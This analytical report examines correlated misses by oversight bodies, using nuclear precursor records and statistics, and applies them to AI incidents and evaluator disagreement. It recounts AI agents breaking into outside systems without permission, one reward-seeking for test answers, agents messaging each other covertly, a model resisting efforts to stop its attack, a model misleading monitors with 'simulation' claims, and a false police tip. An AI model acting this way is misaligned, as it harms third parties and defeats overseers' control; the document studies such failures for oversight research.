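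The record of what failed together is more useful for estimating dependence than the score. The NRC's list of significant precursors includes these:

| Plant and date | What failed together | Cause | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson, March 1971 | Both diesel generators | Workers had moved the oil-pressure switches of both | 0.1% |
| Turkey Point 4, June 1973 | All three emergency water pumps | Missing fuses in their automatic start circuits | 0.1% |
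| Turkey Point 3, May 1974 | All three emergency water pumps | Over-tightened seals on two, a faulty valve controller on the third | 3% |
| Kewaunee, November 1975 | All three emergency water pumps | Resin beads clogged their strainers | 3% |
| Davis-Besse, December 1977 | Both emergency water pumps | A jammed speed governor on one, blown fuses on the other | 3% |
| Salem 1, February 1983 | Both automatic shutdown breakers | The same latch mechanism jammed in both | 0.5% |

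Kewaunee and Davis-Besse have the same score, although a single cause disabled all the pumps at Kewaunee and two unrelated faults disabled them at Davis-Besse. This difference, which appears only in the event descriptions, hardly matters for the reactor's safety on the day but matters a great deal for estimating how often safeguards fail together.

Analysts can use such descriptions to correct the models, and the NRC names common-cause interactions as an example of such feedback. In the simplest case, they compare the number of joint failures on record with the number the model predicts. If a model implies five double failures in 10,000 attempts to start a pair of generators, a record of seven is little evidence against it, since chance alone would produce seven or more about 24% of the time. Twelve or more would happen by chance only about 0.5% of the time, so a record of 12 would be a good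 reason to raise the parameter. An event can also expose a connection missing from the model. Sattison writes that if analysts can't place a notable event on the model, the model may be inadequate, and Basin and colleagues list overlooked dependencies among the things precursor records can reveal.

The correction has to come from outside the model, and not all the available sources are independent of it. The near-miss program and the common-cause database draw on the same plant reports, so an event that appears in both is a single event. The NRC's two other programs for assessing the risk of events use the same plant models as the near-miss program and much the same guidance. One of them grades failings that inspectors find at plants, and the near-miss program accepts its result for many events instead of doing a new analysis. This grading program supplied about half of the 74 precursors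 from 2015–2024. A mistake in a plant model could therefore cause errors in all three programs.

Scoring near misses in AI oversight would raise the same difficulty earlier, because no one has a tested model of how a danger gets past several oversight bodies. Anyone building such a model would have to guess how often the bodies miss the same danger, and the scores would largely reflect that guess.

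### Davis-Besse, 2002

In early 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle at Davis-Besse found that the steel head of the reactor vessel had corroded. Cooling water, which contains boric acid, had leaked through the nozzles that hold the mechanisms for moving the control rods. The NRC scored the event at 6 in 1,000. No event had scored higher since one at the same plant in 1985, and no later event on the NRC's list, which runs to mid-2024, counts as a significant precursor. The score covers both the corrosion and other faults found around the same time, including an emergency drain that debris might have clogged and pumps that might have failed while recirculating water.

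People at several levels had missed signs of trouble. Corcoran lists them from local newspaper reports, so his list doesn't have the authority of an official finding. The plant's staff had cut inspections short and turned down changes that would have made the vessel head easier to inspect. Boric acid deposits had built up there and turned the colour of rust, and filters in the radiation monitors had clogged. An industry group had predicted cracks, and similar plants had found some. The plant had ignored the NRC's criticism of its program against boric acid corrosion. Corcoran also lists falsified audits of that program and poor oversight by the regulator and the industry.

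This is probably the clearest joint miss by oversight bodies in the nuclear record. Both explanations from the first section seem to apply. The design of the vessel head made it hard for anyone to inspect, so the hole was the kind of danger that every body tends to miss. False audit records would also have misled anyone who relied on them, which is contagion between reviewers. The NRC's criticism complicates this account, because the regulator had noticed that the program was weak but had not noticed the hole that the program was failing to catch.

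The score of 6 in 1,000 measures how close the plant came to an accident. It would have been the same if only one reviewer had overlooked the corrosion. To get a conditional miss probability, someone would have to record, for each of the other plants with cracked nozzles, who inspected the vessel head, who missed the cracks and who found them.

The program does record how long safeguards were out of action, which gives a rough idea of how long faults go unnoticed. In 2024, these times ranged from 92 days to a year for faults that counted as precursors. Analysts often have to assume that a fault began just after the last successful test, so some of the times are probably too long. The times also don't show whether anyone other than the plant's own staff had looked. But if the log of AI dangers suggested in the previous section also gave the dates when each danger arose and was found, researchers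 could count how many reviews in between had missed it.

### What never gets reported

The nuclear program depends on compulsory reports, which leave out some events even when compliance is high. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), published after a 2003 workshop, compares near-miss reporting in several industries and includes Sattison's and Corcoran's papers. *Understanding Accident Precursors* (Tamuz 2004), in the same volume, is about what reporting systems miss. At nuclear plants, an event outside the reporting criteria usually stays in the plant's own files, although the NRC's on-site inspector may hear of it. INPO, the plant operators' association, encourages plants to share such events but doesn't require it, and outsiders can't access its system.

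Tamuz also shows how a definition can keep a danger out of the records. Air traffic controllers at New York's La Guardia Airport didn't report one near miss between aircraft because it didn't meet the formal definition of an operational error. When two aircraft came too close, officials could classify the event as a controller's error or a pilot's deviation, depending on whom they held responsible. The two kinds went into separate databases, which made it harder to find a common cause. The same could easily happen in AI if a developer files an event as a security breach and a government institute files a similar one as a loss of control.

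Fear of punishment also keeps people from reporting. American aviation has a voluntary system that gives pilots limited immunity if they report their own violations, and it produces detailed accounts of events that no one would otherwise hear about. But the number of reports varies with people's incentives to report, so it can't be used to calculate a rate. Automatic monitoring counts events reliably but reveals less about their causes. Estimating how often two bodies miss the same danger requires both a reliable count and a detailed account of who looked and what they saw. Tamuz concludes that every system has blind spots and recommends using several, which helps only if their blind spots differ.

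Some reported events were not scored. In 1990, analysts identified 28 precursors and set aside 53 other potentially significant events because they were impractical to analyse or lacked enough information. The figures were 29 and 45 in 1991, and 27 and 51 in 1992. The number set aside fell to zero by 1997, after the NRC had introduced more detailed plant models. Until then, analysts scored only the events that fitted the existing models, and failures with an unfamiliar kind of dependence seem the most likely to have been left out.

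## AI incidents of 2026 read as near-miss records

Nobody scores AI incidents the way the NRC scores reactor events. But in 2026, several AI developers and a government institute published accounts of AI systems that tried to get into computers they had no permission to use, and often succeeded. These accounts are the closest thing AI oversight has to precursor reports, because the harm was small compared with a catastrophe and many of them include the date somebody noticed.

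The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as injury or damage to property. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses both definitions. A break-in that exposes private data is probably an incident, and it is also a hazard if the same behaviour could do far more damage another time.

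In each case below, the danger is an AI model acting on outside computers without permission. The victims aren't oversight bodies, but they were among those best placed to notice it, because they had records of what happened on their own machines.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents for hacking skill, and according to OpenAI (2026), they were looking for the answers to their test. The break-in lasted from the 11th to the 13th, but OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble since May. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's August technical report.

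| Date | Who noticed, and what | What followed | Days since 26 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed | The leaders who handled the July incident didn't know about the messages or their significance | 0 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, and responders traced it to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test could continue | 32 |
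| 5 July | An alert followed an outage, and responders found that an intruder had taken control of an internal software service | OpenAI took the service offline and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July | 40 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had found and contained an intruder | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer | 51 |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own network | OpenAI traced it to its agents and, on 20 July, connected them to Hugging Face | 54 |

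Three groups of OpenAI staff had seen part of the problem before the break-in, but their responses didn't prevent it. A team within a company counts as an oversight body here, so this is arguably a joint miss inside one company. The responders in June may have let the test continue because a hacking test should produce odd behaviour. In July the staff rebuilt the affected service, which wiped the agents' messages, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The staff had not recognised those messages as evidence.

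Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, describe structural secrecy, a pattern in which an organisation's division of labour keeps safety information from the people who could act on it. They find it in the Three Mile Island accident and argue that AI companies are prone to it. OpenAI's account of the observation in late May fits the description well.

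Hugging Face and OpenAI each noticed what was happening on their own machines. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data, it did not know that the intruder was OpenAI's own. The alert on 19 July came from a different part of the agents' activity. The next day the two companies compared stolen credentials and found that they matched. They had therefore detected different parts of the same danger by separate means, within about a week of each other. This is the best evidence in these cases of checks that don't fail together.

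OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, to analyse what the agents had done. It limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The three earlier warnings, which matter most for estimating misses, fall outside that window. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and it is itself reviewing how it handles such incidents.

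### One contractor, four developers

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own records. Starting on 23 July, it checked 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Within a day it had found three incidents in which a model had entered the real systems of an outside organisation (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The earliest dated from April, so Anthropic found it between 85 and 114 days after it happened. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

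All three incidents happened during hacking tests built by Irregular, an Israeli security company that tests models for AI developers. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic. Neither company knew until Anthropic's search.

In one incident, the model put harmful software on a public registry. The registry's own automatic security system removed it after about an hour, but 15 computers had already installed it. The registry did not learn at the time that an AI under test had put the software there. Anthropic told the registry's staff only after Anthropic had done its own search.

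That search also missed a fourth incident, from another Irregular test in January, which went unnoticed for six to eight months. Anthropic found it in August among transcripts (the step-by-step records of what a model did) that the first search had overlooked, while collecting material for a review by METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and an initial filter flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to read. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

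Ecologists use pairs of searches like these to estimate how many animals they haven't seen. If one search finds n₁ cases, another finds n₂ and m turn up in both, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / m. Here that is 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which would mean the two searches found every incident. But the formula holds only if the searches miss cases independently. Anthropic used AI agents to do the reading both times, and it already knew about all four incidents when it designed the second search. If both searches missed the same incidents, the true total is higher than four.

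Anthropic wasn't the only customer with this problem:

- OpenAI acknowledged that one of its models had broken into a real website during an Irregular test, in a post that Willison (2026), a programmer who logs such cases on his weblog, quoted on 5 August.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook, confirmed a similar break-in the same day. Willison quotes its spokesperson, who blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular.
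- Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May.

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular now describes all four companies' cases as the same issue and that it told the developers in late July. Anthropic says Irregular learned of the problem from Anthropic on 27 July. So Anthropic's search seems to have uncovered the other developers' cases as well.

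On 7 August, Irregular declined to say whether any other clients had the same problem, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026). If Constantin's dates are right, Irregular had already told Google by then, but Google did not confirm it for another six weeks. A count of affected developers based on public information in August would therefore have been three instead of four, and there may be more.

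Irregular and its critics disagree about how many incidents there were. Dan Lahav, its chief executive, blames human error and time pressure. He says the company fixed the problem on "the same day where everything happened", according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He may mean the day the company learned of it, because Anthropic's cases go back to January. The first three cases Anthropic reported also used three different fictional scenarios. A critic quoted by The Record objects that a shared root cause "is not the same thing as a single incident". By one count there were nine incidents: four at Anthropic, three at Google, and one each at OpenAI and Meta.

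The alpha factor for a group of four depends on how an analyst codes the affair. It is 1 if she codes it as one event in which all four developers failed together, and 0 if she codes it as unrelated failures. The nuclear rules might exclude the affair altogether, because the contractor lies outside the developers' boundary. None of these results means much without a count of the tests that went as planned.

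Irregular's setup explains why four developers faced the same danger, but not why none of them noticed it. Anthropic already held the transcripts and found three cases within a day of looking. It writes that either company could have caught the problem by checking the internet connection beforehand, watching the logs during the tests or reading the transcripts more thoroughly. The developers probably all assumed that a sealed test environment needs little supervision, and using a different contractor wouldn't have changed that.

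Changing contractors would be hard. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026) lists Irregular, METR and Apollo Research among the few organisations that can run advanced hacking tests on AI models. Two developers that each hire an outside evaluator may easily hire the same one. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary for security professionals, warns that a customer may be unable to find out later whether its tests ran on a faulty setup, because contracts often don't require the evaluator to keep that record.

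### Two cases with thinner records

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's hacking tests that summer. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so the explanation for Irregular's tests, that a connection was left open by mistake, doesn't apply.

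Mythos 5 caused both the institute's case and one of the Irregular incidents. Anthropic reviewed the institute's case and found the model very hard to turn away from its attack, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic also admits that its checks before release hadn't warned it of misbehaviour as severe as the Irregular incidents. This looks like a danger in the model itself that the developer missed and an outside body then encountered.

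In the fourth case, an outside AI evaluator, Transluce, told the Canadian government on 28 September that AI agents had tried to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June, according to the Associated Press. The attempts seem to have failed. Transluce couldn't confidently trace the agents to OpenAI, but it thought their behaviour was consistent with other activity it had attributed to the company. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings. The government said it knew of reports of suspected agent activity and had no sign of a breach.

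### Coding the cases

A simple scheme has three codes. A body caught the activity if it noticed it by itself and stopped it while it was under way. It was late if it noticed by itself only afterwards, and it missed the activity if it learned from someone else or not at all.

| Incident | Body | When it noticed | Days after the activity began | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | By 16 July | 5 at most | Caught |
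| | OpenAI | 19 July | 8 | Late |
| Irregular's tests | Anthropic | 24 July (January case: August) | 85–114 (January case: 182–242) | Late |
| | Irregular | 27 July, from Anthropic | 88–117 | Missed |
| | Google | Late July, from Irregular | Two to three months | Missed |
| | OpenAI and Meta | Late July, from Irregular | Not public | Missed |
| UK institute's test | UK AI Security Institute | By 4 August | Not public | Late |
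| | Anthropic | Presumably from the institute | Not public | Missed |
| Canadian website | Transluce | By 28 September | 123 at most | Late |
| | OpenAI | From Transluce's report | 123 | Missed |
| | Canadian government | From Transluce's report | 123 | Missed |

Several of these codes are judgements. Coding the UK institute as late assumes that it didn't stop the model partway. The Canadian government may have seen the failed attempts in May and thought them too minor to mention. If OpenAI's agents weren't responsible, OpenAI didn't miss anything.

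Calculating the conditional miss probability requires one developer and one second body for each incident. The second bodies are the outside organisations with the best records for each incident: Hugging Face, Irregular, the UK institute and the Canadian government. Anthropic stands in as the developer for all four of Irregular's customers because its account is the most detailed.

The first section defined a miss as a danger not found in time, so a late find counts as a miss. By that definition, the developers missed all four dangers and the second bodies missed three of those four, or 75%. If late finds don't count as misses, the developers missed only the UK and Canadian cases, and the second bodies missed one of those two, or 50%.

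Changing one judgement at a time moves the results much further:

| Coding | Late counts as a miss | Late counts as a find |
|---|---|---|
| As in the table above | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| OpenAI missed the Hugging Face break-in | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| The UK institute caught its case | 2 of 4 (50%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Anthropic couldn't have noticed the UK case, so it drops out | 2 of 3 (67%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |
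| Transluce is the second body in the Canadian case | 3 of 4 (75%) | 0 of 2 (0%) |

All of these codings are defensible. For example, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, which supports the second row. Even if everyone agreed on the codes, the sample would be too small. Three misses in four cases are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 19% to 99%, and one miss in two cases is consistent with nearly any rate.

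The figure in the last row would stay at 0% in a larger sample because of the bias towards caught dangers described in the first section. If late finds count as catches, and any outside body can be the second one, then every published danger that the developer missed was found by someone else. If late finds count as misses, the sample is biased towards missed dangers instead, because incidents mostly become news after a model has done something it shouldn't have.

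### What replaying the incidents adds

Anthropic also produced a small amount of better data by replaying the incidents to see which of its automatic monitors would have caught them. Because it knew what had happened, it could tell when a monitor was wrong. Its new monitors that can block a model as it works reliably caught the behaviour. The filters on Claude Fable 5, one of its public models, would have blocked all three incidents from the July report, and those in its programming product would have blocked two. The monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were a simulation, and the monitors treated this as true.

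Anthropic's own analysts had made much the same mistake. In July they concluded that the models had attacked real targets because the models took those targets for part of the exercise. After further experiments, they decided that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. They wrote that they shouldn't have made such strong claims based on what Claude wrote about its beliefs. The analysts and an automatic monitor had relied on the same misleading text and made errors in the same direction, which is a small example of a common-cause failure. Counting them as two independent checks would overestimate the protection they give.

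The replay covers only three incidents, and Anthropic chose the monitors after it knew what they had to find. But the method doesn't require new incidents. A developer could run all its monitors over every recorded incident, its own and other companies', and publish whether each monitor caught each one. Anyone could then calculate how often two monitors miss the same incident.

### The missing cases and the missing model

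The coding table leaves out dangers that one body missed and another caught quietly, which may include some of the problems that Brundage and colleagues report from pre-release testing. If outside testers had quietly caught ten more dangers that developers missed, the strict figure would fall from 3 of 4 to 3 of 14, or 21%. If there were instead ten dangers that nobody has noticed yet, it would rise to 13 of 14, or 93%. The public record doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth.

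Sometimes the body responsible for a catch doesn't know about it. On 18 July, a small Claude model that was practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to the Associated Press, the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police. Anthropic disclosed the episode on 9 October, 83 days later. The spam check prevented the harm but didn't alert anyone that an AI model had misbehaved.

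Analysts also lack a model that connects an AI incident to a catastrophe, as the plant models do for reactors. For the break-in at Hugging Face, someone would have to estimate what the agents might have done next if nobody had stopped them, which checks stood in the way, and how likely each was to fail. Until someone builds such a model, experts have to judge how much a near miss should count. OpenAI calls the break-in a "warning shot". Lahav attributes his company's cases to a setup error with a simple fix, and puts the chance of human extinction by the end of the decade very close to zero. Two analysts with these outlooks could agree on every date in the table and still give scores thousands of times apart.

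### What the reporting rules collect

Compulsory reports could fill some of these gaps if the rules required the right information. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Three of its four kinds of incident involve actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, death or injury after a developer loses control of one, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth, which is closer to a near miss, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

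On that wording, it is doubtful whether developers had to report any of the four cases. Nobody was injured. The agents at OpenAI got around its controls, but lawyers could dispute whether the agents deceived the company and whether the risk of catastrophe rose materially. A report must include the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of a model. It doesn't have to list the checks that failed or the other bodies that had looked. The law also lets members of the public file reports, so an evaluator such as Transluce could report a case that the developer missed.

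New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows the Californian law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The deadline makes little difference to estimates of joint misses, which depend on what the reports contain.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which are those that lead to death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights. Under a voluntary code of practice, developers should report the chain of events and an analysis of the root cause, including any safeguards that failed or that someone got around. They should also report related patterns from their monitoring, such as data on near misses. Of these rules, the code comes closest to recording which checks failed, but it covers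 only the developer's own safeguards, and it includes near misses only as background to a serious incident. When the code was in draft, Ezell and colleagues pointed out that the EU hadn't explained how to analyse a root cause or what information to use.

The OECD has a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, and it runs a public monitor that collects incidents and hazards, mainly from the news. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is an entry in that monitor. Its AI-generated summary gives a rough cause, misconfigured test environments, and dates the incidents between April and July. It leaves out the January case, which Anthropic disclosed later. It also doesn't mention that the contractor, the developer and at least two victims all failed to notice the problem for months.

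| Rule | Does it cover near misses? | Does it record which checks failed? | Who may read the reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Only deception of the developer that shows a higher risk of catastrophe | No | State officials; the public gets an anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much as in California | Much as in California | State officials |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Only as background to a serious incident | Yes, for the developer's own safeguards | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, under a duty of confidentiality |
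| OECD monitor | Yes, as hazards | Not systematically | Everyone |

The rules that collect the most detail about incidents keep it confidential, which leaves the public with the least detailed source. Ezell and colleagues explain that voluntary databases lack detail because developers rarely publish material that can be sensitive. To find the cause of an incident, investigators need some of that material, including records of what the agent did, documentation of the system and details of the tools it used. Estimating joint misses would also require the names of everyone who had reviewed the system and what each concluded.

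### A confidential program for offshore drilling

American regulators faced a similar problem with offshore oil and gas companies, which had little reason to tell the government about near misses. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics, a federal statistics agency with no power to punish the companies, collects their reports of near misses and equipment failures through a program called SafeOCS. The regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, doesn't see the individual reports.

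A federal law on confidential statistics protects the reports. The bureau may use them only for statistical purposes, so neither regulators nor courts can use them against the company. An employee who wilfully discloses one faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. The bureau's analysts and outside specialists study the reports, and the bureau publishes the combined results.

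Part of the program is voluntary, but federal rules require operators to report failures of certain safety equipment, such as the blowout preventers that seal a well in an emergency. Combining voluntary and mandatory reports addresses a problem Tamuz found in aviation, where voluntary reports gave rich accounts but unreliable counts. The published figures separate failures that crews found in tests and inspections from those that appeared while the equipment was in use. They also compare failures with the amount of drilling activity, which provides a denominator for failure rates.

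An AI version could take reports from developers, evaluators and contractors about the same model. The statistics agency would match the reports to work out who had found a danger and who had looked and found nothing, without showing any of these bodies another's report. Barkett and colleagues instead recommend the anonymous, no-fault system that American aviation uses. Anonymity might encourage more people to come forward, but the agency couldn't tell whether two anonymous reports came from separate bodies.

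The offshore program can publish totals without exposing anyone because many companies drill for oil. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, and they share a handful of evaluators. A published count of developers whose outside evaluator missed the same danger might cover just two companies, which everyone in the industry could name. The agency would probably have to combine several years of reports before publishing, or release only the estimated conditional miss probability without the counts behind it.

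## Disagreement between evaluators of the same AI model

The incidents of 2026 supply only a handful of cases, but evaluators' verdicts are more plentiful because several organisations often test the same model within a few weeks. If one evaluator finds a danger and another reports that it isn't there, one of them is probably wrong, and researchers can learn this without waiting for harm. But if both overlook a danger, their verdicts agree, so joint misses don't show up as disagreement.

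### What two lists can show

Suppose evaluators A and B each check a model for the same 100 possible dangers. A flags 12, B flags 10, and 6 are on both lists. They disagree about 10, since A alone flagged 6 and B alone flagged 4. If every flag is correct, the model has at least 16 real dangers, and any others are among the 84 that neither flagged.

| Real dangers | Missed by both | Joint miss rate | Chance that B missed a danger A missed | Correlation r |
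|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 0% | 0% | −0.45 |
| 20 | 4 | 20% | 50% | 0 |
| 30 | 14 | 47% | 78% | 0.29 |
| 40 | 24 | 60% | 86% | 0.38 |
| 100 | 84 | 84% | 95% | 0.49 |

The two lists are identical in every row, so a disagreement rate of 10% is compatible with a joint miss rate of either 0% or 84%.

Disagreement sets a minimum for each evaluator's miss rate. A missed the 4 dangers that only B flagged, so A missed at least 4 of 16, or 25%. B missed at least 6 of 16, or 38%. Both rates are higher if there are real dangers that neither found.

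### Estimating what neither found

The overlap formula used in the previous section for Anthropic's two searches gives 12 × 10 / 6 = 20 real dangers, which matches one row of the table. B found 6 of the 12 dangers on A's list, or half. If B is just as good at finding dangers that A missed, then B's 10 finds are half of all the dangers, so there are 20.

That "if" is the assumption of independence. Usually some dangers are easier for everyone to find, so B does better on A's list than on the rest. Suppose there are really 40 dangers. A finds 30% of them, B finds 25%, and both find 15%, twice the 7.5% expected under independence. The overlap is then twice as large as it should be for the formula to work, and the estimate comes out at 20, half the true number. In general,

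overlap estimate = true number × (A's detection rate × B's detection rate) / (share that both find)

so positive dependence always makes the estimate too low. Negative dependence makes it too high. This could happen if the evaluators divided up the work, with one concentrating on hacking and the other on biology.

To correct the estimate, an analyst would need to know the correlation very precisely. The correlation of 0.27 from the plugged screens at nuclear plants would imply 29 real dangers and a joint miss rate of 45%. If she knew only that the correlation was between 0 and 0.4, there could be 20 to 44 real dangers, and the joint miss rate could be 20% to 64%.

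### Three numbers and seven unknowns

Evaluators also raise false alarms. If all 10 of the dangers that only one evaluator flagged were false alarms, the model might have only 6 real dangers, and no evaluator would have missed any of them.

| | B flags it | B doesn't flag it |
|---|---|---|
| A flags it | 6 | 6 |
| A doesn't flag it | 4 | 84 |

The four cells must add up to 100, so the table contains only three free numbers. Explaining it takes seven:

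- the share of the 100 possible dangers that are real
- each evaluator's detection rate, which makes two
- each evaluator's false-alarm rate, which makes two more
- how strongly their verdicts depend on each other when the danger is real, and again when it isn't

Checking more possible dangers doesn't help estimate how often two evaluators miss the same one. If they checked 10,000, they would know the same three numbers more precisely but still have seven unknowns.

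Medical researchers have the same problem when they use two imperfect tests for an infection and have no perfect test to show who is infected. They use latent class models, which assume that every patient belongs to one of two hidden groups, infected or not, and that each test has its own chance of a positive result in each group. The simplest versions also assume that the tests are independent within each group, which removes the last two unknowns but still leaves five.

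In *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, Dendukuri and Joseph (2001) included the dependence between tests in their model and based the priors for the unknowns on what doctors already knew. They used the example of a parasitic worm infection among Cambodian refugees in Canada. With fewer than four tests, the estimates depended strongly on the priors even when the sample was large. The method corrects for the correlation between tests if researchers know it precisely in advance. Otherwise, it typically gives wider ranges that reflect the uncertainty.

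For AI evaluators, this means the estimates would depend mostly on the priors. Doctors can sometimes get good priors from patients whose true condition is known from another method. AI evaluators could get them from experiments with a known right answer, or from expert judgement.

### What a third evaluator adds

Three evaluators can produce eight combinations of verdicts, whose frequencies give seven free numbers. If the evaluators are independent within each group, there are also seven unknowns, so an analyst can solve for all of them but has no numbers left to check whether the evaluators are independent. Allowing for every kind of dependence raises the number of unknowns to 15.

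A third list is more useful when every flag is correct. Suppose C flags 11 dangers. Four are on both of the other lists, two are only on A's, two are only on B's, and three are new. The overlap formula now gives estimates of 20 from A and B, 22 from A and C, and 18 from B and C. The evaluators have already found 19 dangers together, so the lowest estimate must be wrong, even though the three estimates seem to confirm each other.

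C's list also provides a small set of known dangers for checking A and B. Of C's 11 dangers, A missed five, and B missed three of those five. This gives an estimated 60% chance that B misses a danger A has missed, compared with the 50% that B's overall rate would suggest if A and B were independent. The 60% is probably still too low, because the dangers C found are likely to be easier to find than average.

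Analysts can go further by assuming that the dependence between any two evaluators is the same whether or not the third flagged the danger. The number that all three missed is then the product of the four counts "all three", "A only", "B only" and "C only", divided by the product of the three counts for exactly two evaluators:

(4 × 4 × 2 × 3) / (2 × 2 × 2) = 12

The estimated total is 31 real dangers, of which all three evaluators missed 12 (39%). If the evaluators were independent, the best estimate would be about 21 or 22 dangers, with two or three missed. But the estimate of 12 is fragile, and would fall to 6 if C had overlooked just one of the four dangers that all three flagged.

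### Two companies test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and, for comparison, on its own. Both therefore tested the same six models: Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company switched off some of the safety filters outside its models so that the other could test the models themselves. The companies published their reports on the same day in August.

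Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report Anthropic's half of the exercise in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Most of the evidence came from an AI agent, a version of Claude, that held long simulated conversations with each model, starting from 250 prompts. Another copy of Claude scored the conversations. Anthropic found no model egregiously misaligned. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Anthropic expected to help with clearly harmful requests, and every model except o3 had some tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily.

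OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. The Claude models were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Sonnet 4 and o3 did best in tests for scheming.

The two reports can't be directly compared danger by danger. On misuse, for example, Anthropic found Sonnet 4 about as cautious as o3, while OpenAI found the Claude models easier to jailbreak than o3. But Anthropic mostly tested whether a model would help when the developer's instructions encouraged it to, which isn't the same as a jailbreak. Anthropic gave no scores for deception because its AI judge often failed to track what happened in complicated scenarios. Anthropic's assessment of o4-mini also varies within its report, which rates the model as good as Claude or better overall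 and later as worse in many respects, including misuse.

Some of the clearest disagreements came from inside one company. Anthropic's first agent had often found o3 better than the Claude models. A second Anthropic agent, based on a different Claude model, found no such advantage after investigating each model 50 times, mostly through short conversations and without a list of scenarios. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Claude looked worse than o3 until staff corrected the automatic grader's mistakes, after which the two performed about equally.

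Each company had also developed its tests on its own models. OpenAI's tests of conflicting instructions replayed conversations that human testers had used to make specific models fail, and OpenAI warns that these conversations may miss weaknesses in other models. Anthropic built its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known problems. Its text-based format for using tools also caused problems for OpenAI's models, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of all conversations. An evaluator probably misses more dangers in another company's models than in its own, so the exercise is weak evidence of how well either company tests its own models.

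Filling in the two-by-two table requires knowing which dangers each company had found in its own models before it saw the other's results. OpenAI writes that the areas for improvement Anthropic identified "generally align" with its own research priorities, which suggests that it already knew about most of them. But the companies exchanged results before publishing, and neither report lists what its company had found before the exchange.

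### Two institutes, one model

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart (US AISI), both then called AI Safety Institutes, tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024. Each ran its own tests, and they published the results in one report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). In the hacking tests, a model passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of ten attempts.

| Institute | Tasks | o1 | Best comparison model |
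|---|---|---|---|
| US | 40 public tasks | 45% | 35% |
| UK | "Technical non-expert" level | 79% | 90% |
| UK | "Cybersecurity apprentice" level | 46% | 46% |

The American institute found that o1 did better than existing models, while the British institute found that it did as well or worse. The two task sets measure different things, so this disagreement doesn't mean that either institute missed anything. The UK set had 47 tasks across several levels, 32 of them private, and o1's lead in the American tests was four tasks out of 40.

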